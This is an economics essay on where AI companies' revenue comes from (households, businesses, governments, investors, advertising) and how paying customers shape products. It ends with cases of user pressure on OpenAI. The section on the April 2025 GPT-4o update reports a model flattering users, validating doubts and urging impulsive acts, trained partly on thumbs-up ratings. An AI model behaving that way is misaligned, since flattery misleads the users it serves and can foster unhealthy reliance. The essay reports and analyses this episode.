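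Later figures are harder to compare. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, a measure much like a run rate, was close to $70 billion. By November the figure was $50 billion, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes part of the revision to accounting. OpenAI's actual third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, more than half of it from businesses. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was about 70% higher, even though far more people use ChatGPT than Claude.

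ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing, according to Neely (2026) in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*. OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of nearly $1 billion, which was about 2.5% of the company's total annualized revenue and less than a dollar a year per user.

### Companies that live on advertising

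Google and Meta show how much larger advertising could become. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $403 billion in 2025, of which about $295 billion, or 73%, came from advertising. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took in about $201 billion, of which about $196 billion, or 98%, came from advertising. Google also earned about $59 billion from its cloud business, which rents computing power and AI models to other organizations.

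Meta earned about $56 in advertising in 2025 for each of the roughly 3.5 billion people who use at least one of its apps every day. If OpenAI earned as much from each of its 1.2 billion weekly users, it would take in $67 billion a year, more than its total revenue run rate in November. ChatGPT may never get near that, because weekly users see fewer advertisements than daily users and many of its users live in poorer countries. But advertising could make people who pay nothing a major source of revenue again.

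Advertising would tie OpenAI's income to household budgets in a new way. A travel company pays to reach people because some of them will book a holiday. If they can no longer afford one, the company will pay less to reach them, however many hours they spend with a chatbot. Advertising revenue therefore depends on household demand even when no household pays the AI company. A fall in household spending would probably hurt Meta sooner than Anthropic, whose clients include companies that sell mainly to other companies.

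xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has a more unusual source of income. The rocket company SpaceX took it over in February 2026, and the combined company sells computing power as well as access to Grok. One of the buyers of that computing power is a rival, Anthropic. Kahn lists SpaceX's AI business among four suppliers to which Anthropic has together promised at least $389.9 billion for computing. Adding up the revenue of all AI companies would count such money twice, first when a customer pays Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays SpaceX.

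### What governments pay

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and businesses, reports its government revenue separately. Governments supplied a little over half of its roughly $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025. They may well be its most important customers, but that total is small compared with the other companies' revenue. Anthropic took in more than $4.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

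Governments' share of revenue is much harder to establish at other companies. Alphabet and Meta report revenue by product and don't disclose a total for public-sector customers. Friar's figures for OpenAI have only two categories, so sales to governments presumably count as business. Anthropic's figures for usage, subscriptions and customer size mix public bodies with private ones. SpaceX earns large sums from NASA and the US military for launches and satellite services, but those contracts don't show what governments pay for Grok.

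In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If Anthropic had received the full $200 million in one year, it would have been about 0.6% of the company's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026. Later contracts may be larger, and some government money arrives indirectly. In late 2024, Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would offer Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir's software. When an agency buys AI this way, the company that makes the model may record the payment as coming from a business.

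Governments can also reduce an AI company's sales to other customers, so their importance to the company can exceed their share of its revenue. Anthropic, which has been in a dispute with the Pentagon, warned investors that government actions could cost it revenue and damage its customer relationships, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

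### Following a bank's payment to its source

The money a business pays an AI company often comes from households. In an example with invented numbers, a bank pays an AI company $100 million a year. The bank gets 40% of its income from households, through account fees, card charges and mortgage interest. It gets 45% from business clients and 15% from governments, mostly as interest on their bonds. The business clients get 60% of their income from households, 20% from governments, 10% from buyers abroad and 10% from companies investing in buildings or equipment.

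If each source of income covers an equal proportion of the bank's costs, the $100 million comes from:

| Final payer | Through the bank itself | Through its business clients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | $40 million | $27 million | $67 million |
| Governments | $15 million | $9 million | $24 million |
| Buyers abroad | $0 | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Companies that invest | $0 | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |

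The AI company's only customer in this example is a bank, but households indirectly provide two-thirds of the money. That is close to their share of US GDP because the bank has ordinary clients. If the customer were a missile manufacturer, nearly all of the money would come from governments, and if it were a bank that serves only billionaires, most would come from capital owners.

Suppose 60% of household spending comes from wages. About $40 million of the AI bill then depends on wages. If wages fell by a quarter and households cut their spending to match, the bank and its clients would lose the income that covers $10 million of the bill.

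The bank might still buy more AI. If its payroll is $3 billion, it could respond to weaker income by cutting staff costs by 5%, or $150 million, and spending another $50 million on AI to do the work. The AI company's revenue from the bank would rise from $100 million to $150 million while the bank's customers became poorer. The AI vendor gains in the same way in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model of layoffs. These gains are limited because the bank can cut each job only once and must eventually pay for AI out of what its remaining customers spend. But AI companies could earn more from businesses for years while the wages that ultimately fund that revenue shrank.

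Households also have little control over the $40 million they pay through the bank. If the bank has ten million household customers, each contributes about $4 a year to its AI bill. A customer could withhold that $4 only by moving to another bank, which probably buys AI as well.

### Start-ups and investors

Some of the money that businesses pay AI companies comes from investors rather than from the businesses' own customers. For example, a start-up might sell a coding assistant that runs on a larger company's AI model. If it collects $90 million from programmers and their employers but spends $150 million on the model, investors cover the $60 million gap. The AI company records $150 million in business revenue, although users paid for only 60% of it. If the investors stop covering the gap, the start-up has to raise its prices or buy less AI, even if its users are as well off as before.

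It is hard to tell how much of AI companies' revenue comes from customers spending venture capital. 程 reports that some investors guessed Anthropic's two biggest customers in 2025 were Cursor, a coding start-up, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant owned by Microsoft. If they were right, Cursor alone provided about an eighth of Anthropic's revenue that year. But Cursor also has paying users, so investors would have covered only some of that, and Microsoft does not need venture capital to pay its bills.

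Investors also fund the AI companies directly. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, summarizes a leaked financial statement in which OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Customers therefore covered about 38% of its costs. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing power. Some of the money investors put into AI companies thus returns to investors as payment for computing.

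Anthropic depends less on investors for its daily costs. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. It needs outside money mainly for its plans. By November it had committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due within a year. Anthropic owes much of this whether or not customers keep buying. Franzen (2026) also points out this mismatch in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

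Investors have provided money on a similar scale. Before its listing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In November, it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). That is more than twice what it had earned from customers in nine months.

Some of that money came from households. The sellers set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors, people who buy shares for themselves (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). If retail investors bought the full 20%, they paid $16.3 billion, more than double what all subscribers paid in the first nine months of the year. A share gives a household a claim on future profits but very little control over the company, because the founders keep a majority of the shareholder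 votes.

Several large investors are governments. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and the Qatar Investment Authority took part in its $13 billion round in September 2025. GIC and Temasek, both owned by Singapore's government, have also invested. Sacra lists these funds but not how much each invested, so their combined share is unclear. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. The Gulf funds' money comes largely from oil and gas, so AI companies can spend it even if no household or business has bought AI.

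Unlike customers, who pay for what the AI does now, investors expect to get their money back with a profit, usually from later customers. They can fund an AI company for years while it has little income from the public, but most will want to know who will eventually pay. A state fund may be more patient if its government also wants data centers in its own country or access to the technology.

### Why businesses overtook consumers

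The shift so far comes from faster growth in business use. OpenAI's consumer revenue grew by about a third in the six months when business revenue caught up, and total US consumer spending was also rising. If falling wages had caused the shift, consumer revenue should have stalled or shrunk as people canceled their subscriptions.

Businesses increased their spending much faster. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, according to Rijo, which means that a group of customers was paying about nine times what the same group paid a year earlier. Households can't easily do the same. Someone with a $20 subscription may move up to a $200 one, but has little use for a thousand AI agents working through the night. A software company can use them, and it can keep buying more as long as their work is worth more than they cost.

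Weak pay may have held consumer revenue back a little. A graduate who can't find work may decide not to subscribe, and that lost sale would not show up in company totals. But lost subscriptions can't explain why business revenue doubled.

Business spending on AI could itself reduce household wages, since some companies buy AI to avoid hiring people. Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest revenue run rates total about $130 billion, while American employees earn roughly $16 trillion a year in pay and benefits. If every dollar of that AI revenue came from American businesses and replaced three dollars of pay, employees would lose about 2.4% of their total pay and benefits. The true figure must be much lower, because the $130 billion includes revenue from consumers, foreign customers and companies that use AI to do more with the same staff. At 2026 growth rates, though, the loss would soon become substantial.

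AI companies have come to rely more on payers other than households before any broad fall in wages or household spending. At OpenAI, this has already changed managers' goals. According to Neely, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff on December 3 that the priority was now revenue rather than the number of ChatGPT users. The free version would stay, but OpenAI would sometimes "build for people and companies who can pay for a new capability" before offering it to everyone.

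## How paying customers shape what a company makes

Companies build for whoever pays them, but they don't weigh every customer's wishes equally. A customer who would keep paying no matter what the company did has little influence over the product, even if they spend a lot.

### The customer who might leave

In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence asked what quality a firm would choose if it had market power, meaning that it could raise its price without losing all its customers. He concluded that the firm would set quality to suit the marginal customer, who is nearly indifferent between buying and not buying, rather than the average customer.

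Take a chatbot with 1,000 subscribers who all pay the same monthly price. The 600 keen users would pay up to $25, and the 400 casual users up to $20. The company charges $20, because charging $25 would drive away the casual users and bring in $15,000 a month instead of $20,000. It could add better privacy protection at a cost of $2 per subscriber. The keen users would value this at $4 a month and the casual users at $1, so it is worth $2,800 to them all and costs only $2,000. But the company can raise its price by only $1 before the casual users leave. It would collect $1,000 more and spend $2,000, so it doesn't add the protection. (Dropping the casual users and charging the others $29 would leave it with even less.)

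A company can also add features that cost more than they are worth to its subscribers. If casual users valued the feature at $3 and keen users at $1, the company could charge $23 and gain $1,000 a month after costs, although the feature would be worth only $1,800 to the subscribers.

Spence's general version uses P(x, q), the highest price at which x people will buy a product of quality q. P_q is the increase in that price from a small improvement in quality, which equals what the marginal customer would pay for the improvement. Because everyone pays the same price, the firm collects that amount from all x customers. It therefore keeps improving the product until

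x × P_q(x, q) = the cost of a little more quality.

For the same number of customers, the best quality for customers and firm together would instead satisfy

∫₀ˣ P_q(v, q) dv = the cost of a little more quality,

where the integral adds up what each customer, from the first to the last, would pay for the improvement. The firm provides too little quality when the average customer values it more than the marginal customer does, and too much in the opposite case.

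Spence's result is weaker when a company can charge different prices for different versions of a product. The chatbot company could sell privacy protection to the keen users as a $4 extra, and AI companies already offer several plans. The result applies best to features that all customers have to share, such as how much a model flatters people.

### When customers want different things

Suppose households want an AI model to criticize companies' products frankly, while business clients want it to be more careful. If the AI company has to choose one policy for everyone, it can compare what it would lose either way. Let R_H and R_I be its yearly revenue from households and from institutions (businesses, governments and militaries). Let e_H and e_I be the share of each group's revenue that the company would lose by deciding against that group. It then sides with the institutions when

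e_I × R_I > e_H × R_H.

The table starts with $20 billion from each group, which is about where OpenAI stood in August 2026. The values of e are invented. They are 6% for households and 4% for institutions, except in the last row.

| Yearly revenue | Loss from deciding against households | Loss from deciding against institutions | The company sides with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion from each group | $1.2 billion | $0.8 billion | Households |
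| Household revenue halves to $10 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion | Institutions |
| Households still pay $20 billion, institutions pay $40 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion | Institutions |
| Households pay $20 billion, institutions pay $3 billion and half of it is at stake | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | Institutions |

In the third row, the company decides against households even though their spending hasn't fallen. In the last row, a few institutions that are ready to leave influence the decision more than a group that pays nearly seven times as much. When both groups want the same thing, such as fewer factual errors, households lose nothing by being the smaller customer.

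The shares at stake matter as much as the revenue, and they can change. People can't cancel over something they haven't noticed, and they are less likely to cancel if the alternatives are no better, so competition between AI companies raises the household share, e_H. A user campaign can also raise it by getting many people to leave over the same issue. An institution may have lawyers who read the terms closely, but it may also have built its software around one model, which makes leaving expensive.

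Falling wages could even raise e_H for a while, because people with tight budgets give up a subscription more readily. If household revenue fell from $20 billion to $15 billion while e_H rose from 6% to 8%, the company would still have $1.2 billion at stake. But once people cancel, the company has no more revenue from them to lose.

The rule is a simplification. A company cares about profit, so a dollar of revenue that costs 80 cents to earn should count for less than one that costs 30 cents. The rule also leaves out reputation, staff pressure and the law.

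### Which drugs companies develop

It is hard to test whether companies develop more products for larger markets, because a good product also creates its own sales. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the US population, which drug companies don't control. As the baby boomers aged, demand shifted away from drugs that young people take and towards those that middle-aged people take.

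Acemoglu and Linn sorted drugs into 33 categories and used a household survey to estimate what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They held those shares fixed and calculated how much changes in the number and income of people at each age would have expanded or shrunk each market between 1970 and 2000. Then they compared these potential markets with federal approvals of new drugs. When a potential market grew by 1%, approvals of non-generic drugs rose by about 4%, and approvals of drugs with entirely new active ingredients rose by 4% to 6%.

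Those figures overstate the response to actual sales, which seem to have grown about 4% for every 1% of growth in the potential market. The number of new drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to sales. Their theory predicts this, because companies keep starting research projects until the expected profit from one more no longer covers its cost, and a market twice as large can support about twice as much research.

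Drug research also seems to have responded to population changes 10 to 20 years before they happened. Developing a drug takes much longer than developing an AI product, so that lead time doesn't apply to AI. But AI companies that expected household incomes to fall could start turning to other customers before they fell.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, estimated a much weaker response. Using sales in 14 countries, they relied on national incomes and deaths from each class of disease to isolate changes in demand that companies had not caused. A 10% increase in expected market size led to only about 2.3% more new drugs. On average, each additional drug required $2.5 billion in extra revenue. They suggest the response is weak because competition cuts into profits as a market grows, or because companies have already made the easiest discoveries.

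Both studies found that companies develop more products for growing markets, but their estimates of how many more differ widely. If a market halved, a proportional response would mean 50% fewer new products, while the estimate from Dubois and colleagues would mean about 15% fewer. Both figures extrapolate from much smaller changes in market size, and neither study is about AI.

Dubois and colleagues point out that most patients have insurance, so the buyer of a drug is usually a national health service or a company that manages drug purchases for insurers, rather than the patient. They cite a study by Blume-Kohout and Sood of the US government's decision to subsidize prescriptions for elderly and disabled people through Medicare. Early-stage clinical trials rose by 2.8% for each 1% that the subsidy added to a market. Drug companies responded to this demand even though much of the money came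 from the government.

### Diseases of people who can't pay

The clearest cases of neglect are diseases that mainly affect poor people in poor countries. A widely cited 2002 study by Trouiller and colleagues reported that only 16 of the 1,393 new drugs marketed between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. Cohen, Dibner and Wilson (2010), in *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases*, recounted with the same method. They found that five of the original 16 hadn't won approval in those years, but their corrected count was 32, which is still only 2.3% of the total.

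The share of new drugs and vaccines made for neglected diseases stayed low from 2000 to 2011. *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000-11)* (2013) counted 850 new products, of which 37 were for these diseases. Most of the 37 were new uses or new forms of existing drugs. Only four of the 336 drugs based on a new chemical were for neglected diseases. Yet these diseases accounted for about 10.5% of the healthy years that people lost to illness and early death, according to Malan, Lasseur and colleagues (2024) in *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development*.

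A shortage of patients can't explain this gap, though some of it could exist because the diseases are scientifically harder to treat. About a billion people a year have a neglected tropical disease, more than twice as many as have a rare, or "orphan", disease. *Profits First, Health Second* calculates that in 2021 drug companies spent $0.58 on research per person with a neglected disease and about $100 per person with an orphan disease. Many patients with rare diseases have insurers or health services that can pay very high prices, and the US government gives companies extra incentives to develop drugs for them.

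Public and charitable bodies have helped pay for neglected-disease products. According to Cohen and colleagues, private industry sponsored 83% of those approved between 1975 and 1999, but only 46% of those approved from 2000 to May 2009. The share sponsored by partnerships between companies and public or charitable bodies rose from 15% to 46%. The later period had only 26 products, so a few approvals either way would change these percentages noticeably. Malan and colleagues find that this research still depends largely on governments, charities and partnerships. Patients have gained new medicines this way, but if a donor loses interest, they can't apply pressure by withholding purchases.

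### Shoppers, radio listeners and newspaper readers

Companies also neglect people who can pay but whose spending is growing slowly. *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (Jaravel, 2018) uses barcode records from American shops between 2004 and 2015. Prices rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth of households than for the richest fifth. Over the whole period, the poorest households' shopping became about 7% more expensive relative to the richest households'. For everything households bought, including housing and services, the gap was 0.37 points a year.

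Jaravel argues that as rich households grew in number and income, companies introduced more products for them, and the competition held down the prices of products they already bought. Organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004 but only 7% more in 2015. To test whether demand was the cause, Jaravel used the different growth rates of shopper groups defined by age, education, race and region. When demand for a type of product grew one percentage point faster, its yearly inflation was 0.42 percentage points lower. Jaravel calculates that this process accounts for over half of the gap in shop prices.

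Demand had to be growing to produce this effect, even if it was already high. If AI companies behave like these manufacturers, they could make fewer new products for households when other customers' spending rises faster, even if households keep spending as much on AI as they do now.

Customers also depend on one another when a product has high fixed costs, which don't change with the number of buyers. In *Preference Externalities*, Waldfogel (1999) uses the title phrase for the benefit people get when others in their market share their tastes. A lone fan of Afghan food in Fargo, North Dakota, won't find an Afghan restaurant there, however much they like the food, because the restaurant needs enough customers to cover its rent.

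An example from Waldfogel shows how people can lose a product even if their tastes and money stay the same. A fruit shop needs ten customers to survive. Five people will eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will accept apples, so a shop selling apples gets its ten customers. If five people who eat only bananas move to town, a banana shop can open with ten customers, and the apple shop closes because the five who prefer bananas have switched.

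Waldfogel compared 246 American radio markets in 1997, where Black and white listeners preferred very different stations. An extra million Black residents was associated with 6.9 more stations aimed at Black listeners, and an extra million white residents with 0.6 fewer such stations. The comparison is between cities at one point in time, so other differences between them may have contributed. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, estimated that the actual mix of stations would be the best one only if white listeners' benefits counted two to three times as much as Black listeners'.

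George and Waldfogel (2003), in *Who Affects Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?*, found a similar pattern in newspapers by race, but not by income or education. This is some evidence against the fear that poorer households will get worse AI, because that fear is about income rather than unusual tastes. If rich and poor readers mostly want the same newspaper, richer readers help pay for something poorer readers like. The same could be true of AI models, except where institutions want something that households don't.

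### When advertisers pay

Because advertisers pay for a chance at users' future spending, even people who use a chatbot for free can reduce the company's revenue by leaving. A company that earns $10 billion a year from advertising might consider adding sponsored recommendations, which would raise its advertising income per user by 20%. If a tenth of its users left, and they had brought in as much advertising income as the average user, its revenue would still rise to $10.8 billion. The change would lose money only if more than a sixth of such users left.

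But if the tenth of users who left were the richest and brought in a quarter of the advertising revenue, the company's income would fall to $9 billion and it would drop the idea. Veiga and Weyl show that who leaves matters in general for companies that bring different groups together, such as newspapers and broadcasters. Such a company caters to users who are close to leaving, especially those who are worth most to it. Advertising gives everyone some influence over a free chatbot, but gives less to people with little to spend.

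*A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms* (Weyl, 2010) extends Spence's result to prices in these businesses. A newspaper that sells to readers and advertisers considers how attracting more of one group benefits marginal members of the other, but ignores the benefit to the rest. Tan and Wright (2018), commenting on the article, point out that its key formulas describe only a company's incentive to change prices slightly. The formulas can be a poor guide to the total gap between the company's prices and the best ones for society.

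Advertising revenue also doesn't reflect how much people value what they get. *Race and radio* (2001) argues that radio stations may not make programs for small audiences, even when the benefit to listeners exceeds the cost, because advertising revenue doesn't cover the cost. A chatbot user with a rare illness might value good advice at thousands of dollars, while an advertisement next to the answer earns the company a few cents. A subscription at least lets that user pay more for better advice.

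### Design choices at AI companies

AI companies have to decide whose instructions a model should put first. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks the instructions of developers, who build products on the models, above those of the products' users. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should also trust businesses more than users in most cases, but businesses can't remove some protections for users. For example, Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

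This ranking is weak evidence that businesses have already gained priority through their spending, because OpenAI first published it in May 2024, when consumers supplied most of its revenue. The ranking also has a practical purpose, since a shop can't run a customer service assistant if any customer can instruct it to give refunds. If institutions' growing share of revenue affects these documents, the change is more likely to appear in the protections for users. A large client might ask for an exception, and the company would have to weigh that client's revenue against the reaction of people who may never learn of the exception.

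More revenue from institutions could make a model refuse either more requests or fewer. A bank may want its assistant to refuse to help a customer prepare a complaint against the bank, while the customer would find that help useful. A company worried about its reputation may want a model to avoid subjects that many people at home would like to discuss. But a security firm may want a model to help with hacking techniques that households would rather it refused to teach.

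Workers have the least influence when their employer buys AI to monitor them. An employer might give 5,000 employees an AI assistant and want a weekly report on who seems likely to resign. The employees use the product, but the employer pays for it, and they can stop using it only by changing jobs. Their objections would cost the AI company money only if the employees persuaded their employer to switch providers, which is harder for workers whom AI could replace.

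Customers can compete for computing power even when they all want the same thing. If an hour on a chip earns an AI company $6 from businesses and $4 from subscribers, a company short of chips will serve the businesses first, and subscribers will get slower answers or lower usage limits. Revenue per hour of computing then matters more than total revenue. Someone who pays $20 a month and asks three questions a day may be very profitable, while a heavy user on the same plan may cost more than $20 to serve. Heavy users at home would therefore probably feel a shortage first.

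### The case that one model serves everyone

The best reason to think households will keep getting good AI is that they use many of the same models as institutions. Training a large model costs the same however many people use it, so a company can spread the cost by selling one general model to everyone. Suppose it would cost $500 million to make a model much less likely to invent facts, and that hospitals and banks would pay an extra $800 million for the improvement, but households only $100 million. The company would not make the improvement for households alone, but it would for institutions, and a student with a free account would benefit too.

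Earning more from institutions could therefore improve the product that households use. Many other products have spread in a similar way. Cars began as goods for the rich, and Jaravel quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought capitalism's achievement was bringing silk stockings to factory girls, not providing more of them for queens. Research for one group can also help another by accident. Acemoglu and Linn note that Viagra came out of research on high blood pressure and chest pain.

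This argument works well for accuracy, speed and security, which nearly everyone wants, but less well for loyalty. A bank and a borrower both want the bank's assistant to be accurate about the loan contract, but the bank may not want it to mention a cheaper loan elsewhere. Better training makes the assistant more capable of serving the bank's purpose, whether or not it suits the borrower.

A shared model also doesn't have to behave the same way for everyone. Once the company has trained it, changing its instructions for a particular client costs very little. This removes some conflicts, since households can have a frank version and businesses a cautious one. In Waldfogel's analysis, lower fixed costs likewise let a market serve smaller groups. But a person whose insurance claim goes through the insurer's version gains little from having a friendlier one at home.

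AI companies may also keep their best features from people who pay little or nothing. Giving everyone the best version of a model might cost little when chips are plentiful, but fewer people would then buy the expensive subscription. Under Brockman's plan at OpenAI, free users would still get these features later.

People with no money can wait a very long time for a product. Moxidectin, which now treats river blindness, began as a veterinary drug. It had a proposed generic name by 1990, but US regulators didn't approve it for people with the disease until 2018. According to Malan and colleagues, a partnership that included the World Health Organization and a US incentive that speeds up the review of another drug both helped bring it to market. AI features can spread much faster because they need no factories or clinical trials. But some versions may still depend on someone paying to adapt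 them, for example to a language spoken mainly by poor people.

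## What users and employees have been able to change

ChatGPT users have pushed OpenAI into changing its conduct at least three times since April 2025. Employees of AI companies have been doing this for longer and have won bigger concessions. In most of these cases the company stood to lose little subscription revenue, so the pressure must have worked for other reasons.

### The flattering update

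On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users, AI experts and former technology executives complained in public, VentureBeat (2025) reported. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

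Users had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had trained the update partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company went with the users' reaction. If it had kept relying on ratings alone, it might have left the update in place.

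Neither of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode mentions cancellations. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the update was fully in place for only about three days, which left little time for many of them to cancel. The complaints probably worked because they embarrassed the company and because the update was easy to reverse. OpenAI already had the older version and could restore it without giving up a contract.

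Some of the effect lasted. OpenAI said it would test for flattery before future launches and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking one. But GPT-4o remained known for its people-pleasing style, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) still mentions ten months later.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o for most users, many people who liked GPT-4o's style protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

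Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the protest, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Lai thinks taking away people's choice of model turned separate complaints into a collective protest, although the data can show only that the two went together.

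A few hundred accounts are a tiny share of a service with hundreds of millions of users, but some of the people complaining were paying customers. OpenAI (2026) says it acted on feedback from some subscribers to Plus and Pro, two of its paid plans, who wanted more time to move creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It restored the model for subscribers, who could cancel, but not for people on the free plan. This is the clearest sign of customer leverage in the three episodes, though OpenAI hasn't said how many subscribers canceled or threatened to.

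OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, six months after users had won its return. It gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. Even if 0.1% of those weekly users had used GPT-4o and paid $20 a month, they would have brought in $216 million a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI would also have kept much of that money, because many of them would have stayed and used a newer model.

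The protest continued but did not bring the model back. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 through March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own replacements. But OpenAI says the earlier complaints shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to add settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

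Getting GPT-4o back may have harmed some of the people who demanded it. According to Wu, OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it caused less unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and added, "I hope it dies soon". Yet in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a new version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

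Subscribers' leverage pushes a company toward whatever keeps them subscribed, which in both GPT-4o episodes included behavior OpenAI itself considered unhealthy. Some protesters, though, had simply lost a tool they used in their business, and being fond of a chatbot isn't necessarily harmful.

### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

In early February 2026, users began organizing a boycott of ChatGPT under the hashtag #QuitGPT. The organizers claimed 700,000 people had pledged to cancel their $20 subscriptions, but Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* describes that number as unverified. The campaign gained a new cause on February 27. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract that day in a dispute over military use of its models, and hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

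The most widely repeated figure comes from the app analytics company Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday. If 10,000 people had uninstalled it on Friday, that would mean 39,500 on Saturday, still a tiny fraction of its users. The number of Americans using the app fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but it was only 2% lower than the week before, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend dip. Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time on March 2, when ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

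The organizers of the OpenAI boycott later claimed 1.5 million participants, and OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) repeats the figure. That total isn't a count of cancellations, because it also includes people who shared boycott messages or signed up on the campaign's website, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI Takes Pentagon's $200M Contract After Anthropic Blacklisted for Refusing Surveillance Terms* (2026).

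OpenAI responded quickly. By March 3, Altman had written to staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement, and OpenAI was renegotiating the agreement to explicitly prohibit domestic surveillance of Americans (Fortune, 2026), though it kept the contract.

If all 700,000 people had kept their pledges, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year. This was less than 1% of its revenue, but close to the $200 million that Intelligibberish gives as the value of the whole Pentagon contract. If enough subscribers had stayed away for long enough, OpenAI could have lost more from cancellations than the Pentagon was paying it.

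OpenAI would have struggled to notice even that loss among its ordinary cancellations. Mark Egan of Harvard Business School and three co-authors studied American card payments up to April 2026. They found that 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of four major AI services, and that each service kept between 20% and 45% of its subscribers for a year, according to Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*. The Algorithmic Bridge puts OpenAI's paying subscribers at roughly 50 million. If OpenAI kept 45% of them for a year, it would lose 27.5 million, or about 75,000 a day. The 700,000 pledges would equal about nine days of those losses.

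Figures from the data company YipitData suggest that subscribers are more loyal. Of Americans who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025, 80.4% were still paying for ChatGPT six months later. At that rate, about 65% would stay for a year, and the pledges would equal two weeks of ordinary losses. Either way, a company can't tell political protest from normal turnover unless people say why they are leaving.

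The campaign was still active in June (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*), but it did not stop ChatGPT's growth. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly app users in May (PYMNTS, *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*). In September people used it a record 61 billion times, by one estimate (EconoTimes, 2026, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*).

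ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market did fall below 50% for the first time and stood at 46.4% at the end of May, according to IT之家's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). But its share was already slipping before the Pentagon deal, as Fortune (2026) had reported on February 5. ChatGPT's largest rival, Google's Gemini, played no part in the dispute.

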